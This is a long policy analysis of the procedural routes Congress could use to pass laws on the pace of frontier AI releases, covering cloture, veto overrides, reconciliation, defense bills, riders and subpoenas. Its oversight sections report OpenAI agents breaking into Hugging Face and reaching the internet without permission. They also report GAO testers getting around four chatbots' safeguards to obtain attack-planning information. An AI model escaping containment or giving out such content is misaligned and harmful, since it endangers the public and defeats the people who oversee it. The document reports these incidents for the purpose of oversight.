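If the House changed the Senate's text at all, the bill would return to the Senate, where opponents could filibuster again. Cantwell would do better to agree on the text with House Democrats in advance, since their majority can pass a bill in a day.

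### How many Republicans?

The table assumes that every seat is full, every member votes, and the House stands at 260 to 175 after the Louisiana runoffs. The last column shows the result if about 5 percent of Democrats (three senators and 13 House members) vote no.

| Vote | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Republicans needed if 5 percent of Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
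| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Override in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 14 |
| Override in the House | 290 | 30 | 43 |

Some Democrats will probably vote no. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports political scientist Gregory Wawro's warning that not every Democrat will "vote in lockstep". Several of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, including Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas. Others might vote no because they find a bill too weak, as Democrats did with the data center bill.

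At least four Republicans have worked on frontier AI bills. Hawley sponsored S. 2938, Young sponsored the bill for voluntary standards, and Cruz and Thune negotiated the duty-of-care draft. But they wanted very different things, and Cantwell's audit requirement goes further than any of their proposals. She would have to weaken it to win some of their votes or find other Republicans to support it.

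The 60-vote rule will probably favor the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act because they are bipartisan, according to the National Law Review (2026). But the FRONTIER Act may be losing that advantage. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. That might win over Democrats who found the original too weak, but it would make Republican votes for cloture harder to get.

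Absences affect the two Senate votes differently. Cloture takes three-fifths of all senators in office, so a senator who stays home is as much use to the opponents as one who votes no. If two Democrats were ill, Schumer would need six Republicans instead of four. An override takes two-thirds of those who vote. If six Republicans stayed away and everyone else voted, the Senate would need

94 × 2/3 ≈ 62.7, or 63 votes

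Overriding a veto in the Senate takes two-thirds of the senators who vote, so all 56 Democrats and seven Republicans would be enough if six other Republicans missed the vote. A Republican who privately supported an AI bill but feared Trump could therefore help override a veto by staying away. Cloture takes 60 votes however many senators are absent, so that senator could help only by voting yes in public.

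### What the president can do

Once both chambers have passed a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If Cantwell's bill reached Trump on Monday, March 1, 2027, he would have until the end of Friday, March 12. If he did nothing and Congress was in session, the bill would become law without his signature. A president who dislikes a popular bill can let it become law this way to avoid either signing or vetoing it.

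If Trump vetoed the bill, he would return it with his objections to the chamber where it started. That chamber votes first on an override, and if it falls short, the other doesn't vote. Democrats would need 17 percent of House Republicans and 25 percent of Senate Republicans to override, so Cantwell might want a House member to introduce her bill and let the House pass it first. A successful override vote in the House would put pressure on undecided senators.

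Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of ordinary vetoes in American history. It overrode one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, which was on a defense bill.

But a veto threat can also start a negotiation. In *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, Shutt and Figueroa quote Trump as saying that he expects to veto many of the Democrats' bills at first and then, after a month or so, tell them what he wants in return for signing. A sponsor might get his signature by giving up the audit requirement or adding something unrelated that he wants. The 11 Senate Republicans needed for an override would still be useful, because Trump would have less reason to bargain if he knew his veto would stand.

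The president can also block a bill by leaving it unsigned if Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it within the ten days. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto" and would have to pass the bill again from the beginning.

Pocket vetoes are mainly a danger at the end of a Congress. The 120th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2029. If a bill reached Trump on December 22, 2028, his ten days, not counting Sundays, would run until midnight on January 3, so he could kill the bill by not signing it. If it arrived one day earlier, the ten days would end on January 2, and he would have to veto it openly or let it become law, provided that Congress had not already adjourned. Sponsors should finish by early December 2028, which would also leave time for an override vote.

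Presidents have sometimes claimed they can pocket-veto bills during short breaks. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a president could not do so during a brief recess if Congress had appointed someone to receive his message. Congressional leaders can protect an AI bill from a pocket veto by appointing someone to receive the president's messages and holding brief sessions every few days during a break.

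### Ending the filibuster by majority vote

The written rules make the filibuster very hard to remove. Ending debate on a change to the Senate's standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if everyone votes. But a simple majority can decide that the existing rules mean something new, a maneuver known as the nuclear option. If Schumer tried it on Cantwell's bill, it would go roughly like this:

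1. The Senate votes on cloture, and the bill gets 56 votes.
2. Schumer claims that a simple majority is enough to end debate on a bill.
3. The presiding officer rules against him, because the rule says three-fifths.
4. Schumer appeals, and 51 senators vote to overturn the ruling.

The decision then becomes a precedent for later bills, although the text of the rule has not changed. Democrats did this for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans extended it to the Supreme Court in 2017. With 56 seats, Democrats could lose five of their own votes and still win.

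Schumer has refused since the election to say whether he would try to weaken the filibuster, according to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. He led an attempt to weaken it for voting rights legislation in 2022, which failed when two Democrats joined the Republicans. After winning the leadership vote 38 to 12, he promised to discuss the filibuster "at great length" with his colleagues, starting very soon, according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*.

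Van Hollen wants to end the filibuster but would leave the timing to his colleagues and first try to win over four Republicans. Andy Kim, a co-sponsor of Warner's proposed AI safety board, called a rules change "a double-edged sword" and also wants to try other routes first. Ed Markey of Massachusetts is more open to changing the rules. Elizabeth Warren, also of Massachusetts, has pointed to existing tools such as reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, while the progressive group Indivisible wants the filibuster gone on the first day, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026).

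Ending the filibuster would achieve very little for an AI bill before 2029. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that Trump could veto whatever a simple majority passed. A bill with enough votes to survive a veto would already have more than the 60 needed for cloture. So the change would only help a bill that Trump would sign but that fewer than four Republican senators supported, and it is hard to imagine an AI bill like that.

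Democrats might still want to pass a strong bill with 51 votes and make Trump veto it before the 2028 election. Schumer has talked of showing Americans "who's standing in the way". But Democrats can already make much the same point under the filibuster by holding a cloture vote that Republicans defeat. The filibuster can also be convenient for a majority, because senators can blame it when they don't want to do something, as Matt Glassman of Georgetown University told The Spokesman-Review in *‘Déjà vu all over again’* (2026).

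The case for ending the Senate's 60-vote rule gets much stronger if a Democrat wins the White House in 2028 and the party keeps Congress. Even then, ending the rule would make a law on the pace of AI releases easier to repeal, and the law might last only until Republicans next controlled the government.

### The Merkley-Daines proposal

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, want to keep the 60-vote threshold but make it less of an obstacle. Krakoff (2026), in *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”*, lists the changes they announced on October 8. Senators could no longer filibuster a motion to proceed, an amendment or a nomination, and would hold one cloture vote before final passage. Bipartisan bills that had cleared a committee could pass quickly with a two-thirds vote, and some could pass quickly by simple majority.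 Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026) reports that the simple-majority route is for "robustly bipartisan" bills, and that the plan would also remove the day of waiting before a cloture vote. Debate after cloture would fall from 30 hours to 12.

Under these rules, Schumer could take up Cantwell's bill on Monday, win cloture on Tuesday and pass it that night or on Wednesday. The bill would still need 60 votes under the ordinary process.

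The majority fast track could make a bigger difference, because Cantwell would need Republican support in her committee instead of on the floor. If Young and one or two other Republicans there gave a bill enough support to qualify, 51 senators could then pass it. But a bill with 60 supporters in the full Senate could fail to qualify if its Republican supporters sat on other committees, as Hawley does. Sponsors would have even more reason to argue over which committee gets a bill, and Cruz would have more influence over AI bills than most members of the minority. The website Legislative Procedure objects that the plan would shift power from the full Senate to some of its members, since it would also limit debate and individual senators' amendments.

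The two-thirds track would not help much in getting a bill to the floor, since it requires more votes than cloture. But a bill that passed this way would have enough support in the Senate to override a veto, as long as no senators changed sides.

Van Hollen endorsed the plan and urged other Democrats to back it. Tim Kaine of Virginia supports it too, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules* (2026). Merkley annoyed colleagues in November, while he was asking for their support, by blocking a vote on changes to a bipartisan bill on construction permits, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026).

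Mesa reports that the plan needs 67 votes and that its sponsors want to hold the vote before Daines retires in January. Republicans hold 53 seats until then, so all 47 Democrats would need 20 Republicans to join them. In the new Senate, Democrats would need only 11, but Merkley would have to find another Republican to lead the effort.

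## Can AI rules be attached to bills that must pass?

Trump would probably veto Cantwell's audit requirement if it reached him alone, but he might sign it as part of a bill he needed. A president has to accept or reject a bill as a whole. Congress passed a law in 1996 that let presidents cancel individual spending items, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 in *Clinton v. City of New York*. If a testing rule takes up ten pages of a 2,000-page bill that also funds the military, the president can block the rule only by vetoing the military funding too.

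Attaching a stalled measure to a larger bill can also get it through the Senate. The House passed the TikTok bill as a standalone measure in March 2024, by 352 to 65, but the Senate did not take it up. In April, House leaders put a revised version into a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and it became law within a week. Senator Cantwell, then chair of the Commerce Committee, backed the revised version, which included the longer deadline for TikTok's sale that she had wanted.

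Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, a must-pass bill, in December 2020, partly because it left in place a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The bill also ordered NIST to write its AI risk framework, so a mild AI provision has already become law over his veto. Many Republicans defied him to pass a bill that set soldiers' pay, though few would have done so for the framework alone.

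Most must-pass bills still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Reconciliation is the exception.

### What the Byrd rule allows

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, which both chambers adopt without the president's signature. The resolution sets how much committees must change spending or revenue. The Senate can debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so the bill needs no cloture vote, and Democrats could pass it in 2027 without Republican votes.

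The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, keeps most other policy out of these bills. Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts six kinds of "extraneous" provision. A provision is extraneous if it:

1. makes no change to federal spending or revenue
2. raises spending or cuts revenue when its committee has missed its budget target
3. falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it
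4. changes spending or revenue in a way that is "merely incidental" to its real purpose
5. adds to the deficit after the years the bill covers
6. changes Social Security

Any senator can object to an extraneous provision. If the presiding officer agrees, the Senate removes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill, unless 60 senators vote to save it. In practice, the parliamentarian hears both parties' arguments beforehand, and leaders usually drop whatever she advises against. A majority could ignore her, but Thune has called that "totally akin to killing the filibuster" (Weil, 2025, *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*).

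**A licensing rule would almost certainly fail.** Its sponsors could point out that fines and license fees bring in money, but the fourth test is whether raising money is the rule's main purpose. In two 2021 rulings that Weil describes, the parliamentarian advised against a higher minimum wage and against legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Budget analysts expected the minimum wage increase to have substantial effects on federal spending and taxes, but she advised against it because it was mainly a change in labor policy. A rule about when a company may release a model has a much weaker connection to the budget than either of those proposals. Under the same limit, Republicans in 2025 could use reconciliation to cut the $200 federal tax on gun silencers to zero, but not to end the requirement to register them.

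**A tax on training compute could survive.** Suppose Congress charged $1 for every 10^18 operations. A company that trained a model with 10^27 operations would owe

10^27 ÷ 10^18 × $1 = $1 billion

The tax would add to the computing cost, which would be roughly $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. It would discourage the largest training runs, but a company that paid it could release its model the same day.

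Congress could encourage developers to delay releases by offering a 90 percent discount on the tax to those that wait 60 days while government testers examine the model. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue and a $1 billion tax bill would save $900 million by waiting. It takes in about $8.2 billion in 60 days, so it would do better to pay the full tax if releasing early raised its revenue over that period by more than about 11 percent, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers.

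The discount has a precedent in a 2022 reconciliation law, which charged oil and gas companies for the methane they leaked but exempted sites that complied with the EPA's methane rules. Opponents of a compute tax would argue that the revenue was incidental to the delay, and a larger discount would strengthen their argument. If Congress set the rate so high that nobody trained a large model, the tax would raise nothing and could fail the first test as well.

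**A funding condition could survive the Byrd rule if it applied only to the money in the bill.** Congress might offer AI developers $2 billion in grants and require recipients to submit their models for testing before release. Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the requirement must be a "necessary term or condition" of the spending. The government could therefore take the money back from a company that broke the terms, but the bill could not let that company's rivals sue it. A developer that didn't want to delay a release for testing could refuse the grant.

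Tax breaks would be harder to refuse. Since 2025, a company that buys $50 billion worth of servers can deduct the whole cost in the first year, which at the 21 percent corporate rate can lower that year's tax bill by up to $10.5 billion. Congress could reserve the immediate deduction for companies that submit their models for testing. Other companies would have to spread the deduction over several years, which would delay part of the tax savings but not reduce the total. The 2022 law similarly gave clean energy projects a tax credit five times as large if they paid prevailing wages, a year after a minimum wage increase failed. Warner has proposed tying data centers' tax benefits to efficiency standards, according to Crowell & Moring.

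Even direct spending can fail the Byrd rule. In 2026 the parliamentarian advised that a $1 billion item for Trump's White House ballroom would need 60 votes, according to *Golden Ballroom Slush Fund Violates Byrd Rule, According to Senate Parliamentarian*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office. She gave the same advice on provisions with nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations in Republicans’ ICE and Border Patrol*.

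The larger problem before 2029 is Trump's veto, so a compute tax would have to be attached to something he badly wanted. The administration had hoped to get extra defense money through reconciliation, but its budget director, Russell Vought, said in December that it was "not considering reconciliation as the path" next year, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*.

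### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

Republicans tried to use reconciliation in 2025 to stop AI regulation. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. It tied the ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own computer systems. Weil argued that nobody could seriously call a national ban on state laws a necessary condition of a computer upgrade.

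Cruz rewrote the provision for the Senate, making the ban a condition for receiving money from a $42.45 billion program that helps states build broadband networks. The bill also added $500 million to that program. Cruz made the change expecting that the House's blanket ban would probably break the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025), the government had already committed the $42.45 billion to states, and the new text would have let the Commerce Department take it back from states that regulated AI companies.

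The parliamentarian cleared Cruz's version, then reopened her review. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced her final advice, which was that the ban could stay only if it applied to the new $500 million and nothing else, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports. That greatly reduced the pressure on states. The program covers 56 states and territories, so the average one would have risked

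$500 million ÷ 56 ≈ $9 million

instead of about $760 million. A state that cared about its AI laws could easily have given up $9 million. Arnold and Bullock, however, thought the text as it stood on June 30 would still affect the full $42.45 billion if a court read it literally.

By then the provision was also losing votes. Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn, who worried about her state's protections for children and consumers, agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban with exceptions. She then decided the language still had problems, and the deal collapsed.

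Blackburn and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the ban altogether. Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that the Senate adopted it by 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The count exaggerates the opposition to the ban, since some senators probably joined the majority once they knew the ban was lost.

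Senators can offer any number of amendments to a reconciliation bill, so they can still vote to remove a provision that the parliamentarian has allowed. Democrats would face this risk with a compute tax in 2027. If all 44 Republicans and six Democrats voted to strike the tax, Vice President JD Vance could break the tie in their favor.

### The annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The armed services committees can write a provision into their bills, usually in June. Members can add one as an amendment on the floor, and House and Senate negotiators can add one when they combine the two versions near the end of the year. By custom, party leaders and the chairs of the committees that normally handle the subject have to agree. The two chambers then vote on a final text that members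 have very little chance to amend.

Negotiators can remove a provision just as quietly. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got them to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans tried again that November to override state AI laws. The defense bill passed in December without such a provision.

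The AI rules that did become law in that bill mostly concern the government's own use of AI. For example, intelligence agencies have to track how safely and accurately their models perform, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). A developer can ignore rules like these unless it wants to sell to those agencies.

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 started the same way. The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version because of the Iran war and the bill's cost (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

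| Version | AI models | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| House, July 2026 | A Defense Department program to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities; the committee's bill also had a framework to deploy models faster | No comparable ban |
| Senate, November 2026 | No general release rule reported | A proposed amendment to ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries |
| Final package, early December 2026 | Text not yet public | Leaders have approved three export bills |

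The position on chips in the first two rows comes from Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House also voted to renew the Defense Production Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. President Biden used that law in a 2023 order that made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one if the act remains in force.

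The export bills gained support in November after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions, Lau and colleagues report. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and he did so on December 3. Eastland describes the three bills:

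- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would tighten limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, after a period of negotiation with allies.

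Leaders expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. These measures would slow Chinese developers but leave American companies free to release models as before.

Sponsors of a pace rule could try the next defense bill, for fiscal 2028. Negotiators would then need the agreement of Cantwell, the likely Commerce chair, among others. Warner's proposal to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models 21 days before release would fit especially well, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department. Warner may also chair the Intelligence Committee, whose own annual bill often becomes law inside the defense bill. But if the schedule resembles this year's, the rule would not become law until December 2027. It would also still need Republican votes to end debate, although Republicans would find it harder to vote against the rule as part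 of a defense bill than on its own.

### Riders on spending bills

Congress has to fund the government every year, and it can attach conditions, known as riders, to the money. Most riders begin with "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to", followed by something Congress wants to stop an agency from doing. They normally last only as long as the funding, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

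A rider controls how the government spends money and usually cannot make a private company do anything. Since December 2014, a rider has stopped the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the department therefore could not prosecute people who fully complied with those laws. But marijuana remained illegal under federal law, and the court warned that the government could prosecute the same people later if Congress let the rider lapse.

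Congress could deny agencies money to buy any frontier model that government testers had not examined. That would matter to a company that depended on government work, but a developer could still sell an untested model to everyone else. The contracts that the Defense Department gave four leading AI developers in July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

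A rider can stop a company when another law already requires the company to get an agency's permission. Researchers need the FDA's clearance to start a human trial, and since late 2015 a rider has barred the agency from accepting applications for trials that involve genetically modified embryos. No such trial can legally begin, even though Congress never passed a separate ban. Congress could block chip exports in a similar way by denying the Commerce Department money to issue export licenses. It cannot block model releases this way today, because no federal law requires developers to get permission. If Congress passed a law requiring licenses for releases, a one-sentence rider could halt them by barring the agency from issuing licenses.

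Riders can also pressure officials who don't want to enforce a law. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could likewise withhold travel money from a commerce secretary who misses the deadline for writing AI testing rules.

Leaders also sometimes add whole laws to a large spending package, and these laws can bind private companies. Senate rules discourage writing new policy into spending bills, but senators often allow it when both parties' leaders have agreed. A December 2022 package banned TikTok from government devices. With enough votes, Congress could have put the broader 2024 TikTok law in a similar package.

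### What a shutdown threat would cost

The next funding deadline is December 11, 2026. Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reports that negotiators were discussing a stopgap into late March 2027, which might also include the defense bill. The new Democratic majorities would then write the next funding bill, so March is probably their first chance to attach an AI rule to a bill Trump needs.

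If Congress attached a testing rule to a spending bill and Trump vetoed it, much of the government would shut down unless Congress overrode him or passed another bill. Democrats could blame Trump for rejecting the money, and Trump could blame Democrats for holding up paychecks over AI. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. Democrats had demanded an extension of health insurance subsidies and got only the promise of a Senate vote. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost the economy about $11 billion.

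A government shutdown over AI rules would also hurt the government more than the AI companies, since it would probably send home many federal model testers while the companies kept training. Voters and senators may have little patience left, since a funding lapse this December would be the third of 2026, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

AI rules would also have to compete with other demands. In the current talks, Democrats want to deny money for offensive operations against Iran, a restriction that Sanders and other senators have called for. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said he would not accept any funding limit that Trump opposed. Cole will lose that chair in January, but Republican senators could still filibuster a spending bill. A modest rider, such as one governing which models agencies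 may buy, is more realistic than a national release rule.

### Why the Congressional Review Act cannot create a rule

Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to cancel a recent agency rule, but not to write a new one. The act fixes the wording of the resolution, which says that Congress disapproves a named rule and that the rule has no force or effect, so senators cannot add a waiting period or a testing requirement. No agency has issued a general rule on frontier releases that Congress could cancel.

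Canceling a rule also leaves the underlying law in place. In early 2025 Congress used the act to cancel the EPA's rule for collecting the methane charge, but the charge stayed in the statute. Congress had to pass another law that summer to postpone it.

Sponsors of an AI law should treat the Congressional Review Act mainly as a threat to their own rules. If the Commerce Department issued its testing rules as late as the autumn of 2028, a president and Congress that took office in January 2029 could use the act to cancel them. The department could not then reissue the rules in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passed a new law allowing it. The AI law should therefore require final rules by the spring of 2028.

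## What can the Senate do without passing a law?

Without a statute, the Senate can investigate companies, refuse to confirm officials and vote on treaties, but it can't use these powers to order a company to hold back a model.

| Who acts | Main tools | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| One senator | Letters, requests for audits, holds on nominees | No. It costs the company some publicity and lawyers' time |
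| One committee | Hearings and subpoenas | No, but the company may have to disclose things it wanted to keep private |
| The whole Senate | Lawsuits to enforce subpoenas, contempt, votes on nominees and treaties | Only indirectly, through an official who uses existing powers or a treaty that the president negotiates |

### What companies give up voluntarily

House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10, the same day as Sanders's letter, and the replies show how much a company will disclose when nobody can compel it. OpenAI got 23 questions and a deadline of August 24, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). It answered a week late. The company said it was building automated shutdown procedures but did not hand over the logs of its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats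 it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

Casar (2026) replied with a list of questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any government agency about the break-in. Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions it was sent either (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Casar could only set a new deadline of September 15. The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, it has been able to have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market (The Next Web).

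On October 28, leading Democrats on several House committees asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to Targeted News Service. That deadline is shorter than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, but compliance is voluntary and the request came from members of the minority. None of the five companies appears to have publicly accepted it by early December. In January, the same Democrats will take control of those committees and could subpoena incident records. But a subpoena normally covers documents that already exist, so Congress would still need a statute, or the companies' agreement, to get prompt reports of future incidents.

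Letters can also be out of date when they arrive. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had resumed training on October 1 (Exame, *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet*, 2026).

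Senators can get evidence without the companies' help by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for an audit. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested one on whether AI could help terrorists. In spring 2026, GAO investigators got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained information usable in an attack from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests. Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed.

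OpenAI had already released Astra when the GAO published the audit on November 18, so the results were partly out of date. But Hassan will chair the Homeland Security Committee in January and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

Companies have more reason to take a committee's inquiry seriously because the committee can follow it with a subpoena. Lying to an authorized committee investigation is also a federal crime, even if the company answers voluntarily. Hawley, who chairs the Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on September 9. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for a wide range of documents by October 1, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

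Hawley complained that outside investigators had seen too little. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. They could not query the model that Hawley said was involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, and OpenAI redacted important details about it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that they looked mainly at one week and did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. A subpoena for internal messages could show when OpenAI knew.

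OpenAI publicly referred senators to what it had already released. "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," a spokesperson said, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. The company does not appear to have published a fuller answer, and Hawley does not appear to have issued a subpoena.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents, but that the senators did not agree on next steps. In an op-ed the day before the hearing, Hawley had proposed a bill to make companies liable for the harm their agents cause if the companies designed them recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls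 for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The inquiry had helped produce a public record and a proposal, but OpenAI resumed training on the day its answers were due.

Republicans lose their committee chairs in January, so Democrats will decide whether to continue the investigation. Blumenthal sent OpenAI his own questions on September 9 and asked for answers by September 24, according to TechSpot. His letter cites reporting that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside audit (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026). He is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and could chair it in January. Under that subcommittee's rules, the chair need only notify the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, while many other committees require a vote or the minority's consent.

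The new chairs will also have to decide how much of their work to do in public. Schumer held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, and Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of them. Companies may speak more freely in private, but a court reviewing a later AI law could not rely on evidence that Congress never recorded.

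### How long a contested subpoena takes

A company usually can't sue to block a Senate subpoena, because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their official work. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply and wait for the Senate to act. The Senate can respond in two main ways.

**Civil enforcement.** To enforce a subpoena, the committee reports a resolution, the full Senate adopts it, and the Senate's lawyers ask a federal judge in Washington to order the company to comply. A 1978 law limits debate on these resolutions, so Democrats should be able to adopt one by simple majority. A company that defied the judge could face fines that grow every day.

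**Criminal contempt.** The Senate can refer a witness who defies a subpoena to the US attorney in Washington, who answers to the president and might not prosecute. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $100,000 fine. In 2024, when Sanders chaired the health committee, Ralph de la Torre, the head of the hospital chain Steward, defied its subpoena. The Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, its first such vote since 1971, and he left the company within a week.

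In the best-known recent civil case, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations fought Backpage, a classified-ads website, during an inquiry into sex trafficking. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused to hand over records of how the site screened its ads and cited the First Amendment, as an AI company might. The last column below shows how long the same fight would take if a committee subpoenaed an AI developer on February 1, 2027.

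| Step | Backpage | At the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| The subcommittee issues the subpoena | October 1, 2015 | February 1, 2027 |
| The Senate votes 96 to 0 to sue | March 17, 2016 | July 19, 2027 |
| A judge orders Ferrer to comply | August 5, 2016 | December 7, 2027 |
| The Supreme Court refuses to suspend the order | September 13, 2016 | January 15, 2028 |

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and released Astra in September. At that rate, a developer could release several models before a court forced it to hand over records about the first.

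Most disputes end much sooner because the company negotiates. On October 1, 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee voted to subpoena the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter. All three agreed to testify and appeared on October 28.

A company can't refuse a subpoena just because the documents contain trade secrets. Courts presume that committees will handle confidential material responsibly, although senators can legally publish it. Companies therefore bargain over redactions, or let committee staff read the documents without taking copies. A committee would be wise to request test results and internal messages rather than a model's weights, because thieves could steal the weights from the Senate and few senators could learn anything from them.

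Employees can also tell a committee what to ask for, but they take a risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders, according to Constantin. A subpoena can help employees who want to testify, because they can tell their employer that the law required it.

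### Nominees

From January, the 56 Democrats can defeat any Trump nominee, or Schumer can refuse to schedule the vote. A single senator can also place a hold, but this is weaker than it looks. Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, held up more than 400 military promotions for most of 2023 to try to make the Defense Department change its policy on abortion travel. He eventually gave up, and the department kept the policy.

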